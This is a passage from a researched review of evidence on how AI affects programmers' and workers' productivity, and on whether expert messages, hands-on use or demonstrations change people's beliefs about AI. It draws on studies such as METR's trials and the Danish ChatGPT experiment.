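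METR concluded that its figures probably understate the gain, because the missing programmers and jobs were the ones for which people expected the most from AI. But METR knows mainly what people expected, and in the first trial such expectations were wrong. Still, a programmer who expects AI to cut a job from 20 hours to two could be badly mistaken and save a lot of time anyway. METR's figures are therefore probably too low, though nobody knows by how much.

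Agents also make it harder to measure how long a job takes. Suppose the programmer's agent spent six hours moving the billing code while he slept, and he spent half an hour checking it in the morning. The job took six and a half hours by the clock but only half an hour of his time. Some participants in METR's trial worked on something else while their agents ran, and found it hard to decide how much time to report.

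### Faster work and more valuable work

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, about how much AI helps them. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). But when METR asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were only 1.4 to 2 times.

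Both answers can be right, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) imagines an engineer who spends half of each eight-hour day writing documents and half changing code. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five, so the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a code change a day. With AI, each takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each.

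| Measure | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old day's work | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| Value of a day's work | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
| Speed on the new day's work | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

The middle row assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, so extra code is worth less without documents to go with it. The engineer can truthfully claim to do three days' work in one, but wouldn't have chosen to spend three days on that work before AI. METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick.

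Nobody checked most of the survey's answers. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more realistic, or too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the results may not represent technical workers in general.

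Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. But InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. AI tools improved greatly in that time, so people's reports don't depend only on how good the tools are. Developers may have raised their standards or begun to count the time they spend correcting AI, or the survey may have reached different people each year.

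Experts also disagree about how to estimate value from measured output. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

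### The efficiency-gain illusion

The newsletter writer mostly gives AI small jobs, where there is less time to save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or making a sentence clearer. Its three experiments used GPT-4o as the chatbot and had 2,691 participants in the United States.

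In one experiment, some people predicted how long a set of tasks would take, while others were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their speed without AI well, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they expected. The time saved was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI added ten seconds. People seem to have overlooked the time it takes to write a request and read the answer. Writing the request took 49 seconds on average, even though people often just copied the instructions. AI made the tasks feel easier, but by less than people had predicted.

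Using the chatbot didn't correct the illusion. In another experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had just worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. The experiment lasted only a few minutes, so it didn't test the effect of months of practice, and some people may have kept using AI out of habit.

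GPT-4o was an old model by then, but a better one wouldn't have made "What is 27 + 56?" any quicker to type. The results apply much less to agents, because an instruction that takes a minute to write can start hours of work. The newsletter writer may be losing time without noticing whenever she has AI tidy a paragraph, while the programmer saves a week.

### Newer evidence on agents

Few trials have compared what people believe about agents with the agents' measured effects. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) ran an early controlled study with people who regularly used AI assistants for programming, and found that agents could help them in ways the assistants couldn't. In a small trial at a robotics company, engineers with an agent took at least as long on every task as those without AI. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports that the engineers' impressions matched the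 measurements. They said they had spent longer both planning and doing the work when they had the agent. The tasks had strict time limits, so engineers who ran out of time would probably have noticed.

A much larger comparison became possible on 12 June 2026, when an American export-control directive shut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, three days after its release. Most of its users switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 of them, along with 8,908 programmers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. It measured the share of proposed code changes that programmers added to a project within a week. For the Fable 5 users, this share was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had Fable 5 (confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

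The title claims more than this result can support. Before Fable 5 came out, these programmers were already merging about 93% of their changes within a week, so a better model had little room to raise the figure. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, authors had merged 95% of the changes themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A stronger model could also have made each change larger or better without affecting the measure. Fable 5 helped with 82% of the programmers' changes in its first three days, but only 27% after it came back. People who had rushed to try it apparently found they could do most of their work without it.

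Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work from code to finished products. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Programmers using the full range of AI tools, including autonomous agents, saved 180% more sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The number of new apps rose across four app stores, but people's total use of new apps did not. The GitHub figures compare adopters with similar programmers a year earlier, so some of the increase may come from people who adopted agents just as they started an ambitious project.

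The gains may shrink because people still have to check the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies and found that agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but reviews then took longer and more changes needed revision. A programmer may therefore be right that he writes far more code, while his company's customers notice little difference.

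### Why people still quote the 2025 trial

On 24 July 2026, a year after METR published its trial, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* presented the 19% slowdown as news. By then, programmers had replaced most of the tools used in the trial, but METR had no reliable new estimate because so many people were unwilling to give up AI for the measurement.

Readers also misunderstood the follow-up in opposite directions. METR had described its result for returning programmers as "a speedup of -18%", where the minus sign means less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review published in August, described the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged" by the follow-up, apparently taking −18% for a slowdown. In April, *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026) had criticized enthusiasts' posts for announcing an 18% productivity boost even though METR had called its own data unreliable.

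Each side can also accurately cite the original trial. Sceptics can point out that AI slowed experts down and that they didn't notice. Enthusiasts can reply that the experts were working on code they knew very well, with models that are now obsolete, and that many programmers later refused to work without AI. The slowdown finding went out of date as the tools improved, but the finding that programmers misjudged AI's effect may still hold, because it was about people. However, it came from just 16 people, and in May 2026 METR knew of no other field experiment that had compared the same people's estimates with their measured results.

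The trial is a good reason to doubt the programmer if he says that AI has made him 20% faster, because he has to estimate how long the work would have taken him without it. He can check whether his agent moved the billing code by testing the code, so the trial gives little reason to doubt that claim.

Even a perfect measurement of his speed would settle only part of his disagreement with the newsletter writer. It would show how AI affects one kind of worker at one time, and METR would have to repeat it under the same conditions to learn how fast that effect was changing. It would also miss work that nobody would attempt without AI. If the company would never have paid someone to move the billing code by hand, the agent gave it a new database without saving any time.

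## Randomized tests of telling people what experts think

Experts' forecasts might settle some questions that the trials can't. Suppose the programmer sends the newsletter writer a page of these forecasts and asks the next day whether it changed her mind. If she says yes, he won't know whether the page persuaded her, she is being polite, or something in the news that morning changed her mind.

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 people much the same question in *Effective AI Outreach*. He gave each person one of four short texts about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about such risks and 81% were more in favour of federal regulation. The survey took three minutes on average. Wilson concluded that it is very feasible to influence how people feel about AI risk.

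The pilot can't support that conclusion because every participant read one of the texts, leaving no control group. Wilson also asked whether "this reading" had affected people's concern, which told them what he was looking for, and he offered three degrees of "more concerned" but only one "less concerned". Twenty of the participants were his friends and family, who by his own account had listened to him talk about AI risks for months. All of this probably raised the 79% by an unknown amount.

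One of the texts described expert opinion, including that most researchers in a large survey saw at least a 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Of the 25 people who read it, 20 said they were more concerned, about the same share as across all four texts. Wilson had assigned the texts at random, so he could compare them fairly, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

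### What random assignment adds

In an information treatment, researchers show a fact or forecast to randomly chosen survey respondents and then ask all respondents the same questions. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) followed the usual steps in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. They asked people how much they knew about the subject, gave different texts to randomly chosen groups, and compared the groups' answers, so nobody had to say whether a text had changed their mind.

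Suppose 2,000 people take a survey, and a random half of them first read that experts expect AI to transform office work within ten years. Afterwards, 46% of the readers and 42% of the others say that AI worries them. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should be nearly alike in their politics, jobs and taste in news, so the best estimate is that the text raised the share of worried people by four percentage points. A week of alarming headlines would raise both figures and leave the difference about the same. If the researchers had instead asked the readers whether the text made them more worried, far more than 4% might have said yes, since people can't observe how worried they would have been without it.

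Even with 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is slightly more than four points, so the text may have had no effect. Effects of this size are common, so the better experiments have thousands of participants. Random assignment also doesn't stop people from guessing what the researchers hope to hear. Asking again weeks later and recording what people do both reduce this problem.

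### ChatGPT in Danish jobs

Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, did ask again. They worked with Denmark's statistical office to invite 100,000 workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists and teachers, to take a survey between November 2023 and January 2024. About 18,000 gave complete and valid answers, and about 12,000 of those were in the two groups compared here.

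Each worker considered six typical tasks from their occupation and judged whether ChatGPT could halve the time an average worker needs for each, without making the result worse. On average, they thought it could for 37% of the tasks. Opinions varied widely within occupations, and most workers said they were uncertain.

The treatment group then saw their own answers next to expert assessments, each with a sentence or two of explanation. The control group saw only a summary of their own answers. Calling the assessments "expert" is a slight overstatement. Humlum and Vestergaard had a GPT model rate the tasks by a published method. They also rated all 66 tasks themselves, reached the same verdicts, and then checked the results with specialists in industry and technology. The ratings were for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

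Someone who already agrees with the experts learns little from them, so the researchers estimated how the effect depended on each worker's starting point. Their result amounts to:

change in belief = −0.021 − 0.149 × (worker's first estimate − expert assessment)

Both estimates are shares of the six tasks, and the belief concerns how many of those tasks ChatGPT could speed up for the worker personally. For example, two accountants have the same six tasks, and experts think ChatGPT could speed up three of them. The first accountant guessed one and the second guessed five. The formula implies that the experts' assessments raise the first accountant's belief by about 0.2 of a task and lower the second's by about 0.4. The accountants started four tasks apart, and they end up about 0.6 of a task closer than they would have been without the assessments.

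The main finding, that the gap between workers and experts shrank by 15%, comes from the 0.149 in the formula. The −0.021 is a small fall in belief that doesn't depend on the worker's first estimate. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that workers may have thought technology experts were too optimistic.

About 4,000 people in the two groups answered a second survey two weeks later, and between 55% and 85% of the effect on beliefs remained. The assessments had at first changed women's beliefs more than twice as much as men's, but that difference had disappeared by the second survey.

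Effects on behaviour were much weaker. Workers who had seen that ChatGPT could save them more time than they thought were slightly more likely to say they would use it in the next two weeks, but the difference could easily be due to chance. After two weeks, they were no more likely to have used it.

### Why the Danes didn't use it more

Many workers who thought ChatGPT would save them time still didn't plan to use it. In the published version of the study, *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, about 23% of those who thought it could halve the time a task took planned to use it within two weeks. Among people who had never tried ChatGPT, the figure was 3.3%.

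When asked why, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use. Fewer than 9% were afraid of losing their job or becoming dependent on the technology. Financial advisers often weren't allowed to use ChatGPT, while teachers tended to say they needed training. Some teachers and journalists thought it would make their work less enjoyable. Some people who said they needed training may just have been reluctant to try ChatGPT. More than half of the control group signed up to receive a sheet on using it in their own tasks, but only 18% opened it.

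Humlum and Vestergaard argue that the experiment confirms that such barriers hold workers back, because beliefs changed but use didn't. The barriers are probably real, but the experiment is weak evidence for them because beliefs changed so little. Suppose a worker's estimate starts 50 percentage points below the experts'. If use depends on belief only as much as it did among the workers surveyed, seeing the experts' assessments would make that worker about one percentage point more likely to use ChatGPT. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about four points or more. A better test would be to give a random group of workers training, or their employer's permission, and see whether they used ChatGPT more.

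### German employers

Employers can remove such barriers themselves. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) surveyed German tax advisers, many of whom employ staff, between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could be automated. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen three-quarters of them some or all of the assessments by the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

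| Occupation | Core tasks that could be automated |
|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% |
| Tax adviser | 62% |
| Auditor | 57% |

The institute counts the core tasks that a computer could do entirely by itself with current technology and divides by the total number of core tasks. If software can do eight of an assistant's ten tasks, the score is 80%, even if the other two take up most of the week. A score of 100% therefore doesn't predict that tax clerks will lose their jobs.

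The employers had underestimated these shares and raised their estimates, especially for clerks and assistants. Those who saw the assessments were also more likely to plan staff training and be open to adopting AI, and they expected higher revenue and profits. But they didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss people, and records of job advertisements showed no change either.

### Three dates for the same future

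*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (Menon and Zhang, 2025) tested how people respond to forecasts, whereas the Danish and German participants had read about what technology could already do. In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts predicted machines could replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given for this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The control group read no date. Everyone then said when they thought their own job and other people's jobs would be automated, how much they worried about it, and which policies they supported.

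Reading a forecast modestly raised worry about technological unemployment when the researchers combined the three groups. It had no measurable effect on support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. Shorter timelines, such as two years, generally didn't worry people more than longer ones. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) also reports that people who had read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, but not by a meaningful amount.

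Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast raised worry by a statistically significant amount. People may have found it more believable than a date two years away, but the difference in significance is weak evidence that it worked better. If the cut-off for significance were four points, a text that raised worry by 4.2 points would pass and one that raised it by 3.8 would fail, even though their effects would be nearly the same.

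The experiment doesn't show whether participants disbelieved the forecasts or were indifferent to them. Someone may have thought the experts were wrong about 2026, or that they were right about the machines but no employer would move that fast. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. Each participant also saw only one date, whereas real experts disagree about dates by decades.

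### A politician's view

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, studied 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They first tested participants' knowledge, paying for a correct answer to one randomly chosen question. Only about 12% of the control group guessed the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country to within five, and most guessed too high. When asked whether chatbots such as ChatGPT work by prediction, by fixed rules or by replicating the human brain, 24% correctly chose prediction. Random guessing would have produced 33%, which means many people held a mistaken belief and weren't just guessing.

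A randomly chosen part of the sample then read a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two. None of the versions included an expert forecast, so the experiment tests the effect of a political argument rather than expert opinion. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they read it more carefully than most people read the news.

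| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points | No significant change |

The changes are relative to the control group, in which 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% would sign one of three petitions about AI. The statements mostly affected people who started with the opposite view. For example, the optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists.

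Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to act is too broad, because the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness. Willingness was also a poor guide to behaviour, since about 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition and about 3% did. The researchers couldn't tell which statement the signers had read, so they measured the effect on intentions only.

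The researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and Germany's government had collapsed, which may have mattered more to participants than the three paragraphs they had read in the experiment.

### When experts agree, and when they don't

Campaigns about climate change often tell people how many scientists agree that humans are causing it. They rely on the gateway belief model, which holds that people who learn that scientists agree will come to believe the claim themselves and then support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments that applied this idea to AI. The messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. People who perceived more agreement had more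 favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it.

These effects on support are indirect. With a single step in between, researchers calculate such an effect as:

indirect effect = effect of the message on perceived agreement × link between perceived agreement and support

If a message raises perceived agreement by 10 points, and each extra point of perceived agreement is associated with 0.2 points more support, the message's indirect effect on support is two points. But only the message is randomly assigned. People who already support AI research may be more willing to believe that scientists agree about it, in which case part of the 0.2 would exist even without the message. The message's effect on perceived agreement is therefore better established than the later steps.

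In *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 people, the message about climate change worked partly by making climate scientists seem more credible, which accounted for up to about 40% of its effect on belief. AI researchers may start at a disadvantage. In a 2025 study described by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, although their views of AI scientists were less politicised. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* attributes the more negative view mainly to concern that AI research is having dangerous unintended consequences.

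A more basic difficulty is that experts disagree about most of what the newsletter writer and the programmer are arguing about. An honest message about when AI will transform work would have to give a range, and none of the experiments described here tested a message that did. A reader might take a wide range as a sign that the question is hard, that the experts are incompetent, or that some of them have something to sell. Each interpretation would affect the reader's beliefs very differently.

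Admitting uncertainty may also affect readers differently depending on what they already think. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) studied this outside AI in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*. They expected that people whose beliefs already fit the evidence would trust it less when told how uncertain it was. If the same is true of AI, the programmer, who already expects rapid progress, might trust a forecast of it less if it is carefully hedged.

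### Who delivers the message

The newsletter writer might trust a scientist more than a journalist, or either of them more than her colleague. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) compared scientists and journalists as sources in an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, and others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read neither text.

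It made almost no difference whether the text came from a scientist or the news. On a scale from −100 (AI will harm the environment) to 100 (AI will benefit it), the positive text raised beliefs by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered them by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news. The source had a statistically significant effect on only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted a refrigerator with AI in it, and with so many comparisons this result could easily be chance.

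But the journalists in the experiment were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientists. We can infer little from the result about messages from an AI company, a politician or a friend. Many people also probably had no firm opinion on the subject. Whichever text they read, participants rated themselves as less well informed about AI and the environment than the control group did. Learning one surprising fact may have shown them how little they knew.

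*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains data from an experiment with a wider range of messengers. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults received information about AI risks from one of six sources, including scientists, governments, AI companies and AI itself. The study had 12 groups of about 53 people each, so it could reliably detect only large differences between any two groups.

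People's trust in a message can depend as much on its subject as on its source. Nikolova and Angrisani found that Americans trusted news of advances in AI less than news of other scientific advances. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. But their texts described different advances, and the one on AI and dating described people who have relationships with chatbots. Some readers may have disliked that idea rather than distrusted AI.

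### Beliefs, worry and action

The experiments used different scales and messages, so their effects can't be ranked precisely. But the messages changed people's beliefs about a specific fact more reliably than they changed any behavior.

| Experiment | Beliefs about AI | Worry or attitude | Policy views and behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Gap to experts shrank by 15% | Not a main outcome | No detectable change in use |
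| Brüll and colleagues | Employers raised their estimates | More saw automation as an opportunity | More plans for training and AI, no change in hiring |
| Menon and Zhang | Expected dates of job loss barely moved | Rose modestly | No change in policy support |
| Battiston and colleagues | Reasons for intervention shifted | No significant change in fear for own job | Views on intervention shifted, then the effect faded |
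| Brodeur and colleagues | Moved by 20 to 30 points out of 200 | Negative text darkened views of AI's effect on humanity | Smaller shifts in support for regulation |

The exception is the expected date of job loss in Menon and Zhang's experiment. An accountant can compare an expert's assessment of one task with her own experience of it, but she can't check a forecast that machines will replace most professions by 2030 this way, and may reasonably give it little weight. Specific claims about what AI can do might therefore convey expert assessments better than broad forecasts, although no experiment has compared the two directly.

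How much a message worries people depends a great deal on its subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Neuroscience News describes three experiments with 10,800 people in which headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Throughout the experiments, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

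A message can make people more worried about AI without teaching them what experts think. In Pew's 2024 surveys, experts were far more likely than the public to be excited about AI, so an accurate summary of their views could make some readers less worried. Campaigners may reasonably judge a message by how many people it mobilises, but the newsletter writer would want to know whether it gave her a more accurate idea of AI.

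### One reading, mostly in 2024

Nearly all of these participants read one text once, for a few minutes. Outside experiments, people hear about AI repeatedly from sources that contradict each other, and they talk about it with colleagues. Repetition might change their beliefs a lot, or they might stop listening. Most of the Danish effect on beliefs remained after two weeks, and the effect of the politicians' statements was gone after two months. But the messages were too different to show how quickly such effects fade in general.

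A bigger problem is that Humlum and Vestergaard, Menon and Zhang, and Battiston and colleagues all finished their fieldwork before any model's time horizon on METR's software tasks had reached an hour. When Menon and Zhang's participants read that machines might replace software engineers by 2026, few could have watched an agent complete a day's programming. The same forecast might persuade more people now that they can see such agents at work, or fewer because people who have heard it many times have already decided what they think.

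*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (Bottan and Preuss, 2026) was registered in June 2026 as a study of 1,500 people. A random half will read that economists believe AI may increase the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, which mostly belong to wealthier households. They will read this immediately before answering questions about inequality and taxes on capital, and the registered plan doesn't mention a later survey.

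## Experiments with hands-on use and demonstrations

People impressed by AI often tell doubters to stop reading about it and try a better model. The advice is reasonable, because someone who watches AI do her work doesn't have to take an expert's word for what it can do. If a programmer lent a newsletter writer his subscription for an afternoon, she could test the agent on a job whose right answer she already knew.

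Researchers don't seem to have tested this exact advice. The main experiments compared people who used AI with people who worked without it, so they don't show what happens when someone moves from a weak model to a strong one. They also didn't specifically recruit doubters.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three short tasks and told the other 537 to work without it. Participants improved an email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answered questions about a complicated text. They then answered questions about their jobs, AI and government policy. The session took about 28 minutes.

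Using ChatGPT first-hand improved people's opinion of AI and had no overall effect on whether they thought they would lose their jobs within five years. The researchers had expected it to make people more hostile to AI and more afraid for their jobs. Those who used ChatGPT were five to eight percentage points more likely to expect AI to benefit people like them and to think its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were seven to ten points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it.

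The survey didn't ask how capable people thought AI was. Most of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful, but in answering an open question about AI and work, they also wrote slightly more about its limitations than the control group did, by about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers had removed 37 answers from the ChatGPT group and one from the control group because ChatGPT had probably written them, so the comparison was no longer strictly randomized.

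There was no overall effect on job worry, possibly because worry rose for some people and fell for others. The table shows the share of people who thought they were likely to lose their job because their technology skills were weak or because someone with better skills would replace them.

| Group | Worked without ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% |
| Men | 8% | 10% |
| People with a degree | 11% | 8% |
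| People without a degree | 6% | 14% |

The rise among people without a degree was statistically significant. They may have realised that a colleague who was good with ChatGPT could outperform them. But the researchers compared many groups on many questions, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

People who used ChatGPT also supported government help for workers more, especially retraining, and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and his co-authors suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but were concerned about others. That is possible, but they were asked only about their own jobs, and those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly less about job losses and government help in the open question. The order of the questions may partly explain the move to the left, since people who had just supported left-wing policies may have wanted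 to sound consistent. The abstract of the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), mentions support for policies that help people back into work, but not the move to the left.

Among participants, 30% already used ChatGPT at least once a week, and another 23% had an account but said they never used it. The results were similar without the frequent users, although less certain. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025) also cautions that people may worry more about their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more.

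### Opinions that faded and habits that lasted

The British researchers didn't ask again later, but Noy and Zhang did in an American experiment from early 2023, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 professionals, such as marketers and grant writers, two writing tasks from their own occupations. Between the tasks, a random half had to register for ChatGPT and could then use it. The others registered for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up took both groups the same effort. About two-thirds of the ChatGPT group had never used it before.

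ChatGPT cut the average time the work took by 40% and improved its quality. People who had access to it became both more excited and more concerned about AI's future effects on their occupation. Their overall optimism rose modestly, by 0.2 standard deviations. These three changes in attitude had disappeared when the researchers asked again two weeks later.

The effect on behaviour lasted longer. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group had used it at work in the past week, compared with 18% of the control group. After two months, the figures were 42% and 27%. In the Danish experiment, reading about what ChatGPT could do had no detectable effect on use. Trying a tool may be more persuasive than reading about it, but signing up may also have removed a practical obstacle. About a third of those who weren't using ChatGPT at work after two weeks said they didn't know about it or had no account.

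The professionals could therefore adopt ChatGPT without a lasting change in how they felt about AI's future. The newsletter writer might likewise keep using the programmer's agent to check links on the help pages and still consider AI's progress modest.

Everyday use can also be less impressive than a trial. Participants rated ChatGPT's usefulness 4.4 out of 5 on average during the experiment, but people who were using it at work two weeks later rated it 3.66. The two averages come from different groups, but Noy and Zhang think real work tasks were harder for ChatGPT because they were longer and more complex. Some non-users said it had no information about their customers or products.

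In a more recent study, *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), teams of students wrote one-page research proposals either with AI or with people only. Participants who worked with AI found it more helpful than they had expected, but they reported a smaller gain in speed than expected and became slightly less confident about using it in research. Human reviewers rated the two kinds of proposal about equally. Only 19 people were assigned to work with AI, and the study compared their answers before and after, so other experiences during the study could have contributed to the change.

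People who have used AI least may have the most to learn from trying it. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 12 of 22 software developers said that using AI during a field study had affected their view of it. Those 12 had used AI less beforehand and were less skilled with it than the others, but had about as much work experience. The researchers asked the developers directly whether their view had changed, which is a weak method for the same reason as in Wilson's pilot. Most of those who explained their answer talked about finding AI useful or using it more, not about how it would develop.

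### Why users and non-users differ

Surveys find much larger differences between users and non-users than these experiments suggest. In Britain in spring 2025, 48% of people who didn't use generative AI saw it as a threat to their job security, compared with 21% of users, according to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*. Among American workers, Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* found that non-users were 31 percentage points more likely than users to call AI a threat to jobs in general. The paper suggested that using AI might work like exposure therapy, because users see its limitations.

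The British experiment gives little support to that idea, since half an hour of use didn't reduce job worry overall. Months of use might, but people who feel threatened by AI may also avoid it, and people in secure jobs may have more chances to use it. The wording of the question matters too. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their own job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%, both among those who used it at work and among those who didn't.

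Gallup found that 71% of Americans who use generative AI every day call AI just another technological advancement, compared with 35% of those who never use it. The survey offered this view as the alternative to seeing AI as a new kind of threat, so the daily users weren't necessarily saying that AI was unimportant.

### An algorithm as the boss

People also encounter AI when it makes decisions about them. In February 2023, researchers hired American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, to find out whether such an experience changes people's views on using algorithms in government. The experiment had three stages, and 1,502 people completed all of them:

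1. Workers gave their opinions on using algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as where to send police patrols, who gets food stamps and who gets parole. They then learned of two possible follow-up jobs, one paying $1 and the other $3. The better-paid job was supposedly for people who could see the bigger picture.
2. Three days later, workers heard which job they had got. Some heard that an algorithm had decided, and others that a named member of staff had. In fact the researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and both jobs involved the same work, which was to rate the tone of eight comments by experts. The comments were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion.
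3. Four to seven days after that, what appeared to be a different employer asked for their opinions on algorithms in government again.

Workers who thought an algorithm had assigned their job were less satisfied with it and put less effort into it. But their views on algorithms in government didn't change, even if the algorithm had supposedly turned them down for the $3 job. Reading comments about AI, however, did affect their views. Those who read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Negative comments reduced support by eight points. Positive comments also persuaded people who had started out sceptical.

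These effects were still there days later, but they were limited to some kinds of decision. Neither set of comments made much difference to opinions about parole or restraining orders, where a mistake can seriously harm one person.

The researchers suggest that people may not connect their own experience with public policy, may judge policy by its effects on society, or may generalise only to similar decisions, so that being turned down by a hiring algorithm affects their view of government hiring but not of police patrols. All three are plausible, but a simpler explanation is that workers learned almost nothing about AI from the experience, because they never found out how the algorithm had judged them or whether it judged other people well. The comments, by contrast, covered accuracy, safety and racial bias, which matter a great deal when choosing between an algorithm and an official. Workers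 also had to rate each comment, pick the most persuasive and explain their choice, so they thought about the comments more than most readers would.

This experiment shows that an experience with AI can affect how someone behaves without affecting their opinion on a wider question. It doesn't show that information is generally more persuasive than experience, because an afternoon with an agent would give the newsletter writer much more evidence about AI than a message saying that an algorithm had turned her down.

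### What a demonstration can settle

A demonstration falls between reading about AI and using it, because the audience sees what a system does but someone else chooses the task. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction, has argued that demonstrations will fail to persuade many people who doubt that risk.

Seeing an AI system do something alarming may not change the mind of an expert who isn't worried, because the expert can look at the system's instructions and training and decide that it was bound to behave that way. Even someone who wouldn't have predicted the behaviour may find it obvious afterwards, and so see no reason to reconsider.

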